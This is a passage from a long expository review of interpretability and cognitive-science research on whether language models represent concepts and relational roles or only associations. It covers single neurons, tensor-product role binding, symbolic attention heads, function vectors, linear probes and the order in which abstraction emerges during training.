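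They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes", or distinct roles. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One of their examples is a Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. The two words end in the same letters, and Colorado also has tornadoes, so the association could be based on spelling or on fact.

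AI agents experimented on the neurons and described them in plain language. Another model then used the descriptions to predict what the neurons would do.

- It could tell passages in which a neuron would fire from random text with 95% accuracy.
- It could simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. When the researchers switched the neuron off, the simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage that they could have repaired.
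- It could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is limited evidence, because random text is easy to tell apart from text about Colorado. Someone who thought the Colorado neuron responded to anything about mountains and skiing would also do well, since few random passages mention either. Passages about Utah, which also has mountains and skiing, would be a harder test. The simulation is better evidence, because the description has to predict the neuron's behaviour word by word and those predictions have to work inside the model.

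These descriptions come close to the fourth mark of a concept, which is that the learner can state a rule that fits its use. But here other models state the rule after studying the neuron from outside, so even an accurate description doesn't show that the model being studied has the concept.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) cast doubt on the first finding. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. The original test had also excluded one group of neurons that processes every token. With that group included, Goodfire's model kept about 18% of its active neurons, compared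 with 7.8% in the original calculation.

A large model may use hundreds of thousands of neurons to process one word. Each neuron could be easy to describe, but probably no single one represents the concept that the word expresses.

### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, judged neurons by the vector they add, because it is the same whatever makes the neuron fire, apart from its size and sign. Their example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds both to a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics share no obvious category, and an automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. But in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John".

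Cases like this help explain why they found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in only about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. The low rate counts against superposition in the neurons, because a neuron that stored cats and violins together should push the model towards both. It is weaker evidence that neurons stand for concepts. The Gospel and the password cracker share only a name, just as a tree and a dog share only the word "bark", and "John" would be a wrong answer on a test of how the two are related. Some neurons surely add more than a name, but a low rate of unrelated outputs can't show whether a neuron stands for a word or an idea.

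Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. This could mean that the model assembles an answer from meaningful parts, or that it adds up associations, as when "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake" together point to "cheese". To tell the two apart, the researchers would need to find out whether the neurons represent how the things are related.

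Neurons do best on the fifth mark, that the internal state affects behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, steered models with the vectors that neurons add, and found that this worked about as well as steering methods that require training. Selected neurons also detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Beating a keyword search suggests that the neurons respond to more than particular words. But steering mostly shows that a neuron can push a model towards a subject. The fifth mark also requires the push to change how the model sorts cases, and a model can talk more about John without classifying anyone differently.

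### What counts as one thing

The dispute over the 90% figure is partly about what it means for a unit to have a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria that researchers use, and notes that the same unit can meet one and fail another. The criteria are whether the unit responds to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a particular concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or resists division into smaller parts. For example, the "John" neuron seems to play a single causal role, but its inputs are not coherent. The Trump neuron doesn't detect only Trump, though it has a short description.

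Cammarata and Tigges both concede that the number of things a neuron responds to depends on what one counts as a single thing. Cammarata adds that it depends on how many weak activations one includes. A *Titanic* neuron, for example, activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. He doesn't think the exact number matters much, and cares more about why things share a neuron.

Describing a neuron that responds to the *Titanic*, other voyages and steam engines as having one main function and some related ones counts a set of associates as one thing. A network that had learned only associations might also have neurons that fit this description. The 90% figure can therefore be correct without settling whether neurons stand for concepts or for linked associates.

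Focusing on strong activations makes neurons look tidier, as it did for the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude. Tigges and colleagues reasonably argue that strong activations account for most of the neurons' effect on the model's performance. But they measure this partly by average loss, which can hide the cases that matter most. In the example of Anna's keys, understanding who saw what improved the average loss by only 0.002. If a model's loss is about 2, a 2.9% rise is nearly 0.06, more than twenty times as much. The weak activations could therefore carry everything the model needs for such sentences and still appear dispensable by this measure.

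The choice of test material raises a similar problem. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that one purpose of studying networks is to predict what they will do in unexpected situations. A description that fits a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text may not fit its behaviour on other inputs, and ordinary text is where a neuron that stands for a concept and one that stands for linked associates would most often respond alike.

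Superposition also remains a problem. In August 2026, two months before Cammarata's essay, Turner, Wu and Batson still assumed in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. They add that even with a perfect list of features, some connections between them would be misleading, because all the features pass through the same narrow residual stream.

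Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need to save space is much greater, but not in the MLP neurons, because overlap everywhere would create too much interference. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence so far. It would explain why single neurons mostly make sense and why some concepts have no neuron of their own.

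Failing to find a neuron for a concept is poor evidence that a network lacks the concept. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise a photograph taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, but they never found a San Francisco neuron. Most of the people CLIP recognises don't have their own neuron either. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that explanations based on the neurons of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, were less complete and harder to understand than ones based on the main directions in which its activity varied.

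Other researchers doubt that the new work changes much. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, was also sceptical, and put the share of the best models' workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Potts's description applies less well to the November studies than to the essay, because the studies tested their interpretations by switching neurons off. Hilton's objection is harder to answer, since a label for every neuron would still not explain how hundreds of thousands of them produce one word.

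None of these studies properly tests single neurons for the second mark. One could test a neuron labelled "cow" by showing the network a cow on a beach, an empty meadow, and a meadow with a sign reading "cow". A neuron for the concept should respond to the first picture but not to the second. The sign is the hardest case because a response to it would show the first mark of a concept but might also repeat the mistake with the meerkat.

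## Whether models represent relations separately from the things related

A neuron that responds to dogs and another that responds to biting would both be active for "dog bites man" and for "man bites dog". Each might represent a concept, but the network could still fail to represent who bites whom. If the network has learned biting as a relation, it should represent the role of biter in the same way whether a dog, a man or another animal fills it.

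### Why adding word vectors is not enough

If the vector for "dog" is (1, 0) and the vector for "man" is (0, 1), their sum is (1, 1) for both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Adding a vector for each role, with (1, 0) for biter and (0, 1) for bitten, doesn't distinguish the sentences either. Both totals become (2, 2), because a sum doesn't preserve which word had which role.

Multiplying each word by its role before adding solves the problem. The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and arranges the results in a grid. Here the rows stand for dog and man, and the columns for biter and bitten:

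$$\text{dog}\otimes\text{biter}+\text{man}\otimes\text{bitten}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{man}\otimes\text{biter}+\text{dog}\otimes\text{bitten}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two sentences now have different representations, and one can recover the parts from each. Multiplying the left-hand grid by the vector for biter gives (1, 0), the dog. Multiplying the right-hand grid by the same vector gives (0, 1), the man. So each representation contains its parts in a usable form, as Fodor and Pylyshyn required.

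The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced this scheme in 1987 as a way for neural networks to hold structured information. If $f_i$ is the vector for a thing (the "filler") and $r_i$ the vector for its role, the general formula is

$$E = W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b,$$

where $W$ and $b$ stretch, rotate, shift and resize the result to fit the network's own vectors. Because of $W$, a network's numbers could follow the formula exactly and still look like noise to someone reading them.

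A network could also tell the sentences apart by having one vector for "dog as biter" and an unrelated one for "dog as bitten". But with 50,000 words and 100 roles, it would need 5 million vectors instead of 50,100, and nothing it learned about dogs that bite would carry over to dogs that get bitten. A 1992 model of story comprehension took its input this way, with one unit for "Albert as agent" and another for "Albert as recipient". Puebla, Martin and Doumas (2019), in *The relational processing limits of classic and contemporary neural network models*, tested it on stories that kept the trained relations but changed who usually did what. For example, they put Albert in a restaurant story, though he had never appeared in one during training. This model and a newer network designed for translation each fell below chance on at least one of three such tests.

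### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

Nobody builds tensor products into language models, but training might produce them. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for them with a procedure called DISCOVER:

1. The researchers guess which fillers and roles a network uses, such as letters and their positions in a list.
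2. They adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ until the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's own vectors.
3. They put the formula's vectors into the network in place of its own and check whether it still gives the right answers.

They began with small networks that reverse a list of letters. When each letter's role was its distance from both ends of the list, the networks still reversed at least 99.98% of the lists. When every letter had the same role, so that the formula recorded only which letters were present, they mostly failed. But the formula without positions worked well for networks that put letters in alphabetical order, a task for which the original order is irrelevant, so DISCOVER doesn't find structure wherever researchers look for it. Giving the formula more to adjust isn't enough for success either, since a scheme with 729 roles, based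 on each letter's neighbours, did worse than the 21-role scheme based on distance from both ends.

The harder test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in four domains: arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. The researchers replaced the model's vectors for the varying part of each problem in every layer. Before the replacement, GPT-OSS solved 76% of the logic problems, 94% of the problems that involved turning a sentence into the passive, and over 96% in the other four tasks. With the best formula, average accuracy fell most in arithmetic, by 2.36 percentage points. The formula describes how the model records a problem, not how it works out the answer.

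This formula gave each word a role suited to the task, such as "adjective describing the object", and let each token's vector also hold information about all earlier tokens. Simpler formulas, in which each vector held information about only its own token or the roles were just positions, did worse on all six tasks.

Matching the vectors doesn't yet show that the model uses their separate parts, so McCoy and colleagues also edited them. To move "clever" from the lawyer to the doctor, they subtracted the product for "clever" in its old role and added the one for its new role:

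$$E' = E - W(f_{\text{clever}} \otimes r_{\text{object adj.}}) + W(f_{\text{clever}} \otimes r_{\text{subject adj.}}).$$

GPT-OSS should then answer as if the prompt had described a clever doctor. The table gives the share of edits that had the intended effect.

| Domain | Edit | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Replace a number, so that −2 + 3 × −4 becomes −2 + 8 × −4 | 97.8% |
| Arithmetic | Swap two numbers | 97.8% |
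| Code | Change which function the program calls | 95% |
| Code | Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
| Language | Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Language | Move a phrase such as "near the gardener" | 89.2% |
| Language | Move a clause such as "who surprised the gardener" | 95.8% |

The average across all 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%, so most of these examples are above average. The result is still strong, because a model that kept only associations between words would have no separate role to change. Editing a word's own vectors was nearly enough to change the word, but it worked much less well for changing the word's role, because traces of the structure were spread over the vectors of other words.

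The best evidence that the model keeps roles separate comes from testing the formula on new combinations. The researchers fitted it to sentences in which "scientist", for example, was never the subject, then tested it on sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. If the model stored "scientist as subject" as an indivisible unit, its vector could not be predicted from "scientist" in other roles and other words as subjects. Guessing would then be the only option, and with $n$ unfamiliar pairings in an example, a guess about which filler went where would be right one time in $n!$, or one in six for three pairings. The formula did substantially better than this in every task except arithmetic.

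GPT-OSS's training data presumably included many sentences with scientists as subjects. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that networks often handle new combinations badly. In a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. Networks may build orderly vectors only for combinations that appeared in training. If so, their representations would have separable parts, but the networks couldn't recombine them freely, which is the main benefit of having separable parts.

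The subject of a sentence is also not always the one who acts. In "the man was bitten by the dog", the man is the subject but the dog is the biter. The roles in these sentence tests were positions or grammatical functions, which stay the same in a sentence about biting and a sentence about hiring. In seven language models, roles based on word order fitted the vector for the full stop after a sentence better than roles based on grammar did. But in two of the GPT-OSS tasks, edits based only on word order mostly failed, while edits based on grammar worked. So GPT-OSS represents more than word order, but the study doesn't establish that it has a single role for whoever does the biting.

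### Three kinds of attention head

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tried to find the parts of a model that apply a relation. They gave Llama 3 70B puzzles made of random words, in which the third word repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). After "lamp river lamp" and "seven cloud seven", for instance, the model should continue "green door" with "green". It got 95% right, although association between the words could not help it.

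The mechanism depends on attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. A head computes a query $q_i$ for the current token and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for each token up to that point. The better the query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the head takes:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

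where $d$ is the number of entries in a key. Where a head looks and what it copies are therefore separate matters, which is what makes abstraction possible here. A head can find the earlier "lamp" by comparing words, and then copy only its position.

Yang and colleagues found three kinds of head, working one after another:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, look from the third word of each example to its earlier copy. They copy mainly where that word stood, so their output amounts to "same as the first", whichever word it was.
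2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, look from the end of the prompt to the third words of the examples and predict that the next word should also be "same as the first".
3. Retrieval heads, in the later layers, look up the first word of the unfinished example, "green", and pass it on as the answer.

To check this, the researchers paired prompts such as "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp". Both end in the same word, but the word has a different role in each. Copying the output of a few early heads from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the other rule's answer. Since the word was the same in both prompts, the heads must have carried its role. Switching off the most important heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to nearly zero. To do as much damage with the least important heads in the same layers, the researchers had to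 switch off almost all of them.

The separation isn't perfect, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head still contain traces of the particular word. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same.

Sameness may also be an unusually easy relation for a language model, since attention works by comparing vectors. A relation like "is kept in" is very different from "same as the first". But Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found that attention's built-in comparison is not essential. They trained small networks on similar puzzles, and even those without attention came to represent roles in a way that affected their answers. However, the small networks with attention applied the rule by a different method from Llama's.

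The training material mattered much more. Li and Webb measured how often they could switch a network to the other rule's answer by subtracting its average state for one role and adding its average state for the other. This worked 98% of the time when any word could fill either role. When each word always had the same role in training, the networks still scored close to 100% on new puzzles of that kind, but the swap almost never worked. These networks had learned which role went with which word, which was enough to solve the puzzles. Some of them failed when the researchers reversed the words' roles, although networks trained with a larger vocabulary still succeeded.

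### Vectors for relations

If a model represents "opposite of" separately from "hot" and "cold", researchers should be able to extract it and apply it to other words. Function vectors, introduced in 2023, come close to this. To build one, researchers give a model a list of pairs such as hot–cold and tall–short, then shuffle the answers so that the list no longer illustrates a relation. They restore one attention head at a time to its state from the original list and note which heads do most to bring back the right answer. They then add up the outputs of those heads to get the function vector. Adding this vector to the model's state for a new word such as "fast" can make the model answer "slow" without any examples in the prompt.

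The heads that produce function vectors are mostly the symbolic induction heads from the ABA puzzles. Yang and colleagues scored every head on both measures and found a correlation of 0.82. The correlation with ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier copy of a word and repeat what followed it, was only 0.13.

But a function vector for a relation such as "opposite" also encodes the format of the question. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) compared prompts about the same relation in different forms, such as open questions and multiple choice, and found that the vectors changed with the form. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports the same for a range of models. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors grouped by question format rather than by relation, and within a format they were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90.

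Both papers also identify what they call concept vectors, by choosing heads whose outputs are similar for the same relation, whatever the format. These heads are mostly different from the ones that drive the answer. When researchers add the vectors to a model's state, function vectors work better in the format they came from, while concept vectors carry over better to other formats and languages. So the model contains a more abstract version of the relation but relies more on a less abstract one. The 2025 paper also failed to find stable vectors for "previous" and "next", which suggests that some relations have no abstract version of this kind.

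In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported a clearer separation between a relation and the thing it applies to. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence that asks for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages, some for smallness and others for opposites, while separate features determined the language of the answer. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

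Shared features for smallness are weak evidence by themselves, because translations in the training text link "small" with "petit" directly. The interventions are more convincing. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question. When they kept the features for opposites and replaced those for smallness with features for heat, it gave the word for "cold". They could therefore change the relation and the thing independently, as one would expect if the model represents them separately. However, the shared processing had stronger direct links to English answers than to answers in other languages. The researchers also estimated that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

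### Information that a model contains but may not use

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect something in a model's internal state $x$, by finding weights $w$ and a threshold $c$ such that $w \cdot x > c$ whenever that thing is present. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues built probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in *What are They Thinking?* (2026). A standard objection is that a probe may learn the concept itself instead of detecting it in the model. To address this, they also trained probes on scrambled labels or inputs to see whether accuracy collapsed, and cut the probes down to fewer than 80 adjustable numbers, which still gave good results. Such controls help establish that the model's internal state contains the information, but a probe would succeed just as well if the model never used it. Testing whether the model uses it requires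 an intervention like McCoy and Yang's.

In *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent*, Gawin (2025) applied a probe to relations themselves, using BERT, a 2018 language model that learned to fill in missing words. Gawin gave the model 3,600 pairs of concepts, each related by category (a dog is an animal), part and whole (a wheel is part of a car) or function (a stove is for cooking). The probe identified the type of relation for 79% of new pairs, compared with 33% expected from guessing. With scrambled labels, it did no better than guessing.

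Gawin then checked whether pairs with the same type of relation had similar vectors. The correlation between actual similarity and the ideal pattern was only 0.04. Further training on the three labels raised the correlation to 0.77 and accuracy to 90%. He concludes that BERT's ordinary training gave it associative cues to relations, and that it acquired an organised representation of them only through the further training.

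The low correlation is a real problem for the view that predicting words automatically sorts a model's representations by relation. The extra training rewarded the model for making exactly these three groups easy to separate, which makes the rise to 0.77 less surprising. The 79% may overstate what BERT had learned about relations. "Cooking" is an activity, and a probe could learn that pairs ending in an activity are usually functional without detecting any connection between the stove and the cooking. Scrambling the labels doesn't rule this out, because it also breaks the link between word type and label. Testing the probe on each word alone would have shown how much the pairing added.

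BERT also received only two words, with no question that depended on how the concepts were related. Llama's function vectors, by contrast, come from prompts that require a particular relation. A model might construct the relation only when the task depends on it.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared the sentence "the lawyer saved the author" with one that has the same meaning ("the author was saved by the lawyer") and one that reverses the roles ("the author saved the lawyer"). People rated the sentences with the same meaning as more similar, but in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the vectors for the sentences with reversed roles were closer together. In a second experiment with 1,200 sentences in 12 grammatical forms, probes found little sign of the roles in the models' main vectors, but some of BERT's attention heads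 tracked who did what, regardless of the grammar.

Vectors can be very similar and still record the difference perfectly, however. Suppose a model's vector for a sentence consists of the plain sum of its words, multiplied by 3, followed by the four numbers of the tensor product. "Dog bites man" is then (3, 3, 1, 0, 0, 1) and "man bites dog" is (3, 3, 0, 1, 1, 0). Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{9 + 9}{\sqrt{20}\,\sqrt{20}} = 0.9,$$

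although the last four numbers give a complete record of who bit whom, and later layers could rely on those numbers alone. Overall similarity shows how prominent a piece of information is, which need not match how much the model uses it. This limits the results on BERT's relations as well as those on the lawyer and the author. The probes in the second experiment are harder to explain away, though they looked for a simple linear signal in models that are now old.

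*Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2026), a brain-imaging study published in eLife in October 2026, raises the same issue. (This is James Fodor of the University of Melbourne, not the philosopher Jerry Fodor.) The researchers scanned 30 people while they read 108 sentences, divided into six groups with similar vocabulary. One group included "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". For each pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the brain's responses were and compared this with the similarity that various models assigned. The correlations below are for pairs within a group, where vocabulary does little to distinguish the sentences. The last column compares the models with similarity ratings from about 500 other people.

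| Source of the similarities | Correlation with the brain's language areas | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Five transformers, the design behind language models | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of the sentence's meaning | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word vectors sorted by role | 0.070 | 0.683 |

The word average did worst because it makes sentences with swapped roles look almost identical, while the brain's responses to them differ. The transformers had the same problem to a lesser degree. Models with explicit roles did better, which supports the idea that the brain gives more weight to who did what than these networks do.

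However, the correlations with the brain scans are all small, and people's ratings of the sentences were nearly uncorrelated with the scans. If people's judgements of the sentences don't match the scans, a model's failure to do so is poor evidence that it misrepresents their meaning. The five transformers were also mostly older systems designed to summarise a sentence in a single vector, although most layers of Llama 3 8B gave a similar result.

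Fodor and colleagues stress that they have not shown that transformers fail to represent roles. When they asked GPT-4 directly how similar the sentences were, its answers correlated with people's ratings at 0.838, higher than any method in the table. They had also built the model that matched the brain best by using GPT-4 to label who or what had each role in all 108 sentences, including the one in which the director brings the cameraman to the equipment.

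## In what order abstraction appears

Vygotsky thought that children form concepts late, after years of grouping things by similarity and association. A concept and a pseudoconcept can give the same answers but may develop differently, so we might be able to tell them apart by watching a network learn.

Researchers use "stage" to mean a period of training, a group of layers that each input passes through, or a step in a series of models of increasing size. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, looked at where features appear across all three, and found clear thresholds over training and over model size. Only the first sense is development as a psychologist would understand it, because the layers of a trained model all exist at once and a large model does not grow out of a smaller one.

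### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Rogers and McClelland (2007), in a précis of their book *Semantic Cognition*, describe a small network that learned facts about four plants and four animals. For example, given "canary" and "can", the network had to output "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". Each plant and animal had its own input unit, so the input for a robin was no more similar to the input for a canary than to the input for a rose.

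They stopped training at intervals to compare the network's representations. After 50 passes through the facts, all eight were nearly alike. After 100, the plants had separated from the animals, but the oak was still closer to the rose than to the pine. After 150, trees had separated from flowers and birds from fish.

This happens because some properties vary together. The network at first represents all animals alike, so learning that a canary can move also improves its answers about robins and salmon. Learning that a canary can sing makes it predict that salmon can sing too, and the next training example about salmon reverses the change. The effects of training on shared properties therefore add up, while those of training on individual properties mostly cancel out until the network can distinguish the animals.

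Infants seem to follow the same order. At seven to nine months they distinguish animals from furniture, but not yet fish from birds, when experimenters control for how similar the objects look. Children say "dog" before "animal", which seems to contradict this order. Rogers and McClelland reply that children start naming things later, when they can already distinguish categories at both levels, and that their network can also learn names like "dog" first.

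However, a network that treats an oak and a rose alike because it can't yet tell them apart has not abstracted anything, since it has learned no differences to ignore. The later state, in which oak and pine are distinct but close together, is better evidence of a category.

### Why learning comes in jumps

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived this order exactly for a simpler network. It has two layers of weights, and its neurons only add up their inputs. They break the training data down into patterns of properties that vary together, such as the pattern that separates things that move from things with roots. Each pattern has a strength $s$, which is larger if the pattern explains more of the data. If $a$ is how strongly the network has learned a pattern, it grows according to

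$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a),$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. The factor $a$ appears because the network multiplies its two layers of weights, and neither layer can improve much until the other already carries some of the pattern. Learning is therefore very slow at first, then speeds up, and finally levels off as $a$ approaches $s$. Starting from a tiny value $\varepsilon$, the time to get within $\varepsilon$ of the final value is

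$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the distinction between plants and animals has strength 1, the distinction between birds and fish has strength ¼, and the starting value $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. The first takes $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ units of time to learn and the second takes $4 \ln 250 \approx 22.1$, or 3.2 times as long. The logarithms keep the ratio below 4, but it rises to 3.6 when $\varepsilon$ is one millionth and approaches 4 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks further.

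The table shows how much of each distinction the network has learned at various times, for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The last column is for a shallow network, which has only one layer of weights.

| Time (in units of τ) | Plants and animals | Birds and fish | Either one, shallow network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 1% | 86% |
| 4 | 75% | 3% | 98% |
| 6 | 99% | 7% | Over 99% |
| 12 | Over 99% | 62% | Over 99% |
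| 16 | Over 99% | 92% | Over 99% |

At time 6, the deep network has learned one distinction almost completely and has barely begun to learn the other. This could reasonably be called a stage, even though the data and the learning rule never changed. The shallow network learns both distinctions at the same rate and has no stages.

The deep network also makes temporary mistakes. Partway through training, it predicts more strongly that a salmon can fly, then less strongly once it separates fish from birds. Children hold similar false beliefs that nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones. Saxe and colleagues point out that such errors are hard to explain if learning only adds one association after another.

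Networks learn distinctions in an order that depends on how strong each one is in the data, not on how abstract it is. Broad distinctions usually come first because many properties vary with them. Saxe and colleagues show that if middle-level categories such as birds and fish are unusually different from each other, the network learns that level first. By the same logic, if cows and grass nearly always appear together, a network should learn the combination early, whether or not it ever forms a separate concept of a cow.

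Word co-occurrence alone can also produce the broad-to-fine pattern. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* considers an idealised tree of categories in which words co-occur less the further apart they are. It proves that, after one overall pattern, the strongest patterns in the word vectors separate broad branches such as plants and animals, and weaker ones separate finer categories such as birds and fish. Simple word vectors and the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a language model, both had this structure. The proof covers how strong the patterns are, not when a network learns them, but Saxe's result suggests that a network would learn the stronger ones first. Broad-to-fine learning is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned more than associations.

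### What language models learn first

Researchers can study the order in which abstraction appears in a language model by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, examined 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models. They used a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that describes all the checkpoints with one shared list of features. Each feature has a separate vector for each checkpoint, and the vector's length shows how strongly the feature is present there.

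Very early in training, the models learned little except how common each word is and which word tends to follow which. Their loss fell close to the lowest value possible with that information alone. Most features that training produced began to form only around step 1,000 of 143,000. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that recognise a repeated sequence or depend on wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

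So the models did begin with associations in the plainest sense, and more complex features tended to come later, but the tendency was weak. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time at which the features peaked, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The top rating was for features with "diverse contexts unified by an interesting theme", so a feature that responds to things that are only associated with each other, such as the Golden Gate Bridge and Alcatraz, might well qualify.

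After word pairs, a model could learn the habits of individual words and only later notice what they share, or it could learn about whole classes first. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested this with verbs in GPT-2 small. Verbs such as "give" and "sell" lead to a recipient ("to the family"), while verbs such as "go" and "walk" lead to a place ("to the airport"). At many points in training, the researchers compared the model's forecasts for the word after "to the". If $A$ and $B$ are the forecasts for two verbs and $M$ is their average, the difference is

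$$D(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x A(x)\log\frac{A(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x B(x)\log\frac{B(x)}{M(x)},$$

which is zero if the forecasts are identical. A model that knew only word pairs would score zero for any two verbs, because the last word before the gap is always "the".

Differences between the two classes appeared 50 training steps before differences within them. In a second pair of classes, with verbs such as "speak" and "spray", both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. Differences between verbs in the same class never appeared first, but they continued to grow until the end of training.

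For comparison, Jian and Manning built a simple learner that only counted which words accompanied each verb, and it did the opposite of GPT-2. Verbs of the same class first became less alike because of chance patterns in the text, and the "give" verbs became alike again only after many more examples. GPT-2 therefore did not start from a separate list of associated words for each verb. Still, a class of verbs followed by similar nouns is a modest abstraction, and the study covers only one small model.

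*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) found the same order in a network trained on an invented grammar. It reports that the network had learned the broadest categories by step 24,000, the middle ones by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000. The grammar's words referred to nothing, so the order must have come from the grammar's statistics.

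*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) seems to contradict these results. It found that Pythia's features went from detecting particular tokens to detecting whole groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This change continued even after the model's accuracy had levelled off.

Both findings could be correct. Early in training, a model may treat the verbs of a class alike because it hasn't learned what distinguishes them. It may only later form a feature that picks out the class despite those differences. The second finding would then be closer to real abstraction than the first. Testing this would require using both methods to track the same words in the same model during training.

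### Phases within a single reading

A trained model also transforms each input as it passes through the layers. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) measures the intrinsic dimension of the representations at each layer, which is the number of independent ways they vary. If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours within it. On a flat sheet the number quadruples, and in $d$ dimensions it grows by a factor of $2^d$. This growth therefore reveals the dimension, even if the points lie on a curved surface inside a much larger space.

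In five language models with 32 layers each, representations had 4,096 numbers but an intrinsic dimension only in the tens. This dimension peaked in the middle layers, with the peak usually starting around layer 6 or 7 and mostly over by layer 20. Untrained models had no peak, and shuffling the words of the text greatly reduced it, so the peak depends on learning and on meaningful input.

In this phase, probes became worse at recovering the length of a sentence or the particular words in it, but they reached or came close to their best accuracy at judging whether a sentence was grammatical, whether it made sense and whether it described two events in a plausible order. Cheng and colleagues conclude that this is where the model forms its first full abstract description of the text. Models whose peak began earlier also predicted text better, with a correlation of 0.65 between how late the peak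 began and how badly the model predicted.

"Abstraction" here means moving from the surface of a sentence to its grammar and meaning. This fits the first mark of a concept, that it holds across surface forms, but the probes don't test whether the model distinguishes instances of a concept from things merely associated with it. A higher dimension also means that the representations vary in more ways, although abstraction might be expected to leave fewer. The model probably discards some details of wording while working out many new facts about the sentence's meaning.

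The peak is well established. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) found it again, with a second late peak in some models. The link between the peak and meaning is less settled. An earlier study placed the processing of meaning in the valley between the two peaks, though it averaged over all the tokens, while Cheng and colleagues used only the last.

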